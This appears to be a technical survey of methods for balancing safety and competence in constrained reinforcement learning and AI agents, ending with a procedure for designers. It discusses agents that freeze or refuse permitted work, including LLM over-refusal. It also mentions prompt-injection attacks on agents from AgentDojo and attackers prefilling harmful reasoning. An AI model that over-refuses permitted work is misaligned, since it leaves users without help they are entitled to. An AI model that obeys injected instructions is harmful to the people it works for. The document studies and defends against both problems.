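In the racing task, a wheel skid counts as a violation. All of PPO-Lagrangian's violations came in the first 200,000 of its 1 million steps. It finished with a lower return than random driving, which scored 3.9, so it had almost certainly stopped racing. CAP kept driving, but it skidded in nearly half of its 200 training episodes and finished slightly above the limit on violations.

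Adapting κ can't be why CAP kept driving, because κ can never fall when the limit is zero, just like the PID method's running total. More likely, the model became less uncertain as data accumulated, or κ stayed small throughout this short run. CAP has no proven bound on lost performance. Because it estimates cost from a single episode, one lucky episode can also make it less careful than it should be.

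### A bonus for safety that levels off

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), change the shape of the penalty instead of its weight. Let x be the estimated cost minus the limit, so that x is negative when the agent is within the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty with a fixed weight is λx, which means that every further reduction in cost earns the same benefit, even when the agent is already far inside the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, uses λf(x), where

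f(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and f(x) = α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

Inside the limit, f(x) is negative and acts as a bonus. The bonus grows as the agent moves away from the limit, but never exceeds λα. Past the limit, the penalty rises steadily. The slope of f gives the benefit of reducing cost by a little more:

| α | At the limit | 0.5 below the limit | 2 below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.007 | Almost 0 |
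| 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

If cost is a count of unsafe steps and the limit is 25, an agent with a cost of 23 and α = 0.5 gains almost nothing from reducing its cost to 20. This removes a reason for excess caution in an agent that already meets its limit. It does little for an untrained agent still far above the limit, where the penalty has its full slope.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O with a limit of 25 and chose a different α for each group of tasks. On speed-limited running tasks, with α = 0.5, IP3O generally stayed within the limit and achieved good returns. Two other methods achieved higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit. On goal and button tasks, with α = 0.1, the agents earned much more reward but frequently violated the limit. On a third group of tasks, with α = 1, they complied best but earned slightly less reward. When Hazra and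 colleagues varied α on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, 0.1 again led to more reward and more violations than 0.5, while values above 0.5 did not significantly improve safety. Because these settings are tuned to the benchmarks, a designer would have to tune α again for a new task.

Hazra and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the error from using this penalty in place of the true constraint. One term in the bound is λα|log h|, where h sets the point at which the bonus stops growing. They ran their experiments without this cut-off (h = 0), which makes the term infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for the agents they tested. Another of their theorems requires λ to be at least as large as the optimal multiplier, so designers still have a reason to guess high.

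### Floors relative to a known policy

A floor on performance addresses lost competence more directly. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a company that already has a reliable policy and wants to learn a better one without doing much worse along the way. At every time t, the agent must satisfy

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − m) × the baseline policy's expected reward over the same time,

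where m is the permitted shortfall. Their algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of what a new policy would earn. If using that policy might break the condition, the algorithm runs the baseline instead.

Suppose the baseline earns 10 points per delivery and m is 0.1. After 20 deliveries with the baseline, the robot has 200 points and needs only 180. It can then try a new policy for two trips, even if they earn nothing, because 22 trips require 198 points. A third trip that earned nothing would leave it short of the 207 points required after 23.

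Garcelon and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop manager who decides how much stock to order each month. The baseline rule earned an average of 0.565 per month, compared with 0.603 for the best possible policy. Over 100 runs, the conservative algorithm never broke the condition in the first 15,000 steps, while the same learning algorithm without the floor broke it often, especially when m was small. The conservative algorithm learned more slowly at first because it had to follow the baseline until it had accumulated some reward above the floor.

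They also prove that the condition holds with high probability and that the share of time spent on the baseline shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the baseline's long-run performance is known and that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. A robot that can break beyond repair or stand still forever violates the second assumption, so the main theorem does not cover literal freezing. The paper also gives a version for fixed-length episodes, which suits a delivery robot better because each attempt starts afresh.

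The floor applies to the running total, so the robot can freeze temporarily and still meet it. After 1,000 successful deliveries at 10 points each, the robot could earn nothing on the next 111 and remain above the floor. A designer who can't accept that also needs a floor for each day or each delivery.

Whether the floor limits over-caution depends on the baseline. These are the floors for the delivery robot in the opening example with m = 0.1:

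| Baseline | Its return and cost | Floor | Policies that meet the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 and 0 | 0 | All four |
| Long way round | 7 and 0 | 6.3 | Long way, short detour, straight across |
| Straight across | 10 and 4 | 9 | Short detour, straight across |

If the baseline stands still, a frozen robot meets the reward floor. A baseline that drives straight through the water sets the floor too high for the one useful route with no safety cost. The long way round is a good baseline because it is both competent and safe, but the reckless route still meets the floor, which applies only to reward, so the designer has to add a cost limit. With a limit of 1, the long way and the short detour remain, and the robot can lose at most 2.7 of the 9 points available at that level of safety.

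A performance floor and a cost limit can also contradict each other. If the baseline drives straight across and the cost limit is zero, no policy satisfies both. Finding this contradiction before training is useful because it shows the designer that the required performance came from taking risks the limit forbids.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Language models rarely have a λ that a designer can cap, but the designer can change which part of a response each reward applies to. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that safety-trained models often use their written reasoning to justify a decision they have in effect already made. A model can't learn to tell when the dangerous reading of a request is wrong if it never examines that reading.

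Their training method gives the reasoning and the final answer separate rewards. On a harmful request, the reasoning reward rises as the model explores the harmful interpretation, up to a cap, while the answer reward rises with safety. On a harmless request, the method rewards helpfulness. In principle, a model asked how to "kill" a frozen program could then consider the violent meaning, reject it and answer the question.

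Kim and Kumar found that training was stable only when each reward applied to its own part of the response. When they added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. When they left out responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, the model stopped exploring in its reasoning.

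The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar measured how often it resisted two kinds of attack and how often it answered harmless requests that look dangerous, from XSTest and two similar test sets. They combined the two rates, s and c, as √((s² + c²)/2):

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
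| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger model | 0.909 |
| Answer-safety reward only | 0.892 |

This formula overrates models that refuse everything. A model that resists every attack but answers no harmless requests scores 0.71, slightly more than a model that manages 70% on both. The problem is smaller for SEAR, which must have answered at least 85% of the harmless requests to score 0.930, even if it was perfectly safe. Given its score, the model trained only for safe answers could have answered anywhere from 77% to 100% of them, so the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals.

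SEAR's answers did not become less safe. When an attacker wrote the harmful opening of its reasoning, its answers scored 0.901 for safety on one test set, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only for safe answers. On another, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769. However, the reasoning itself may contain harmful material, which matters if users can read it. An agent may also call tools partway through its reasoning, before a final answer can correct it. Kim and Kumar tested only chat requests, and their results are empirical, with no guarantee.

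### Risk budgets for tasks with many steps

An agent that checks each action separately may let small risks add up. It may also refuse an action that would be acceptable in a task with few other risks. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, instead give the whole task one risk budget, which the agent uses up as it works.

Before each step, their system, TAS, generates several possible outcomes of the proposed action. Fixed rules and a language model score the risk of each. TAS then averages the riskiest outcomes, giving the most weight to the worst, and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the risk is too high, TAS blocks the action and prompts the agent for another. After a few failed attempts (three, for instance), it returns a safe standard reply and ends the task.

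Suppose an agent has a risk budget of 20 and has used 7 to read a customer's file and write an email. Sending the email has an estimated risk of 15, but only 13 is left, so TAS blocks it. If the agent instead proposes saving a draft, which has a risk of 3, the work can continue.

Pan and colleagues compared TAS with other defences on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. These are the results for agents built on GPT-5.2:

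| Defence | Successful attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 76.91% |
| TAS | 1.36% | 76.43% |
| GuardAgent | 1.41% | 50.04% |
| Sentinel | 4.41% | 14.59% |

GuardAgent stopped nearly the same number of attacks as TAS but made the agent about a third less useful. Most of that loss was unnecessary on these tasks, because TAS was about as safe without it.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, TAS reduced the average success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt from 76.9% to 45.2% across four models. Performance without an attack was 63.6% with TAS and 61.8% with no defence. The budget check contributed to this protection. Removing it for GPT-5.2 raised the success rate of direct attacks from 48.4% to 81.3% and left performance without an attack almost unchanged.

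For all four models, a larger budget raised utility and lowered safety because it let through more harmless steps and more dangerous ones. Pan and colleagues suggest a budget of about 20, a value they tuned on the same kind of direct attack as in their main results. The budget limits only estimated risk, so the real harm can exceed it if the scoring underestimates how risky an action is.

A risk budget shared across steps can also make an agent over-cautious on long tasks. Forty harmless steps with an estimated risk of 0.6 each would add up to 24, so an agent with a budget of 20 would stop before the end. Benchmark averages can hide this if most of the tasks are short. Tests without an attack may also miss refusals of authorised work that looks risky, but AgentBoundary's matched tasks would reveal them.

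### A procedure for designers

The following procedure is a synthesis of these methods and the evaluation checks described earlier. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Set the safety requirement first.** Decide how much cost is acceptable before looking at any returns, and whether the limit applies to the average or to every episode. Otherwise it is tempting to choose whatever limit makes the agent look good.

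2. **Run the null policy.** Record the return and cost of doing nothing. If doing nothing breaks the limit, as it would for a robot in a forklift lane, the agent needs a safer fallback than stopping where it is.

3. **Find a competent baseline that meets the limit.** It can be a hand-written controller, an older policy or a cautious human operator. If nothing available is both useful and safe, train an agent on the same task with harmless obstacles to check that it can learn the skill. A floor based on an unsafe or idle baseline is worse than none, because it gives false confidence.

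4. **Sweep the penalty on training tasks.** Start at λ = 0 and include weights high enough to make the agent freeze. Use at least five seeds per weight and report each run separately, along with its safe success rate, violations and unfinished episodes. For a language-model agent, vary the risk budget or the penalty for needless refusals instead, and test on matched permitted and forbidden tasks.

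5. **Apply the limit, then the floor.** Discard every weight that breaks the cost limit. Among the rest, keep those with at least a chosen share of the safe baseline's return, such as 90%. This avoids the main flaw of the 75% rule, which measures loss against an agent that may be unsafe. Choose the safest remaining weight if extra safety is worth the lost return, or the one with the highest return if it isn't.

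6. **If no weight qualifies, find out why.** Training may be stuck, in which case better information about the hazards or a method such as *SB-TRPO* may help more than a different weight. If no better-scoring policy turns up, the floor and the limit may be incompatible, and the designer has to relax one of them openly or not deploy the agent.

7. **Let the penalty adapt within tested bounds.** An adaptive λ or κ should respond to violations that actually occurred and should be able to fall as well as rise. Log it during use. A weight that stays at its cap suggests that conditions have changed or that the agent can't meet its limit.

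8. **Repeat the tests under changed conditions.** Use tasks that played no part in choosing the settings, with more hazards, larger obstacles, longer jobs and worse sensors. Hao's arm looked needlessly careful until the pillars grew, and Waymo's checks worked until hundreds of cars needed help at once. Vary the cost limit too. In the hidden-goal grid world, agents that had trained with only one budget earned less and had higher costs when the budget varied, compared with agents that had practised with many. In the other four environments, varied training didn't reliably lower costs, so practice under many limits can't replace this last round of tests.
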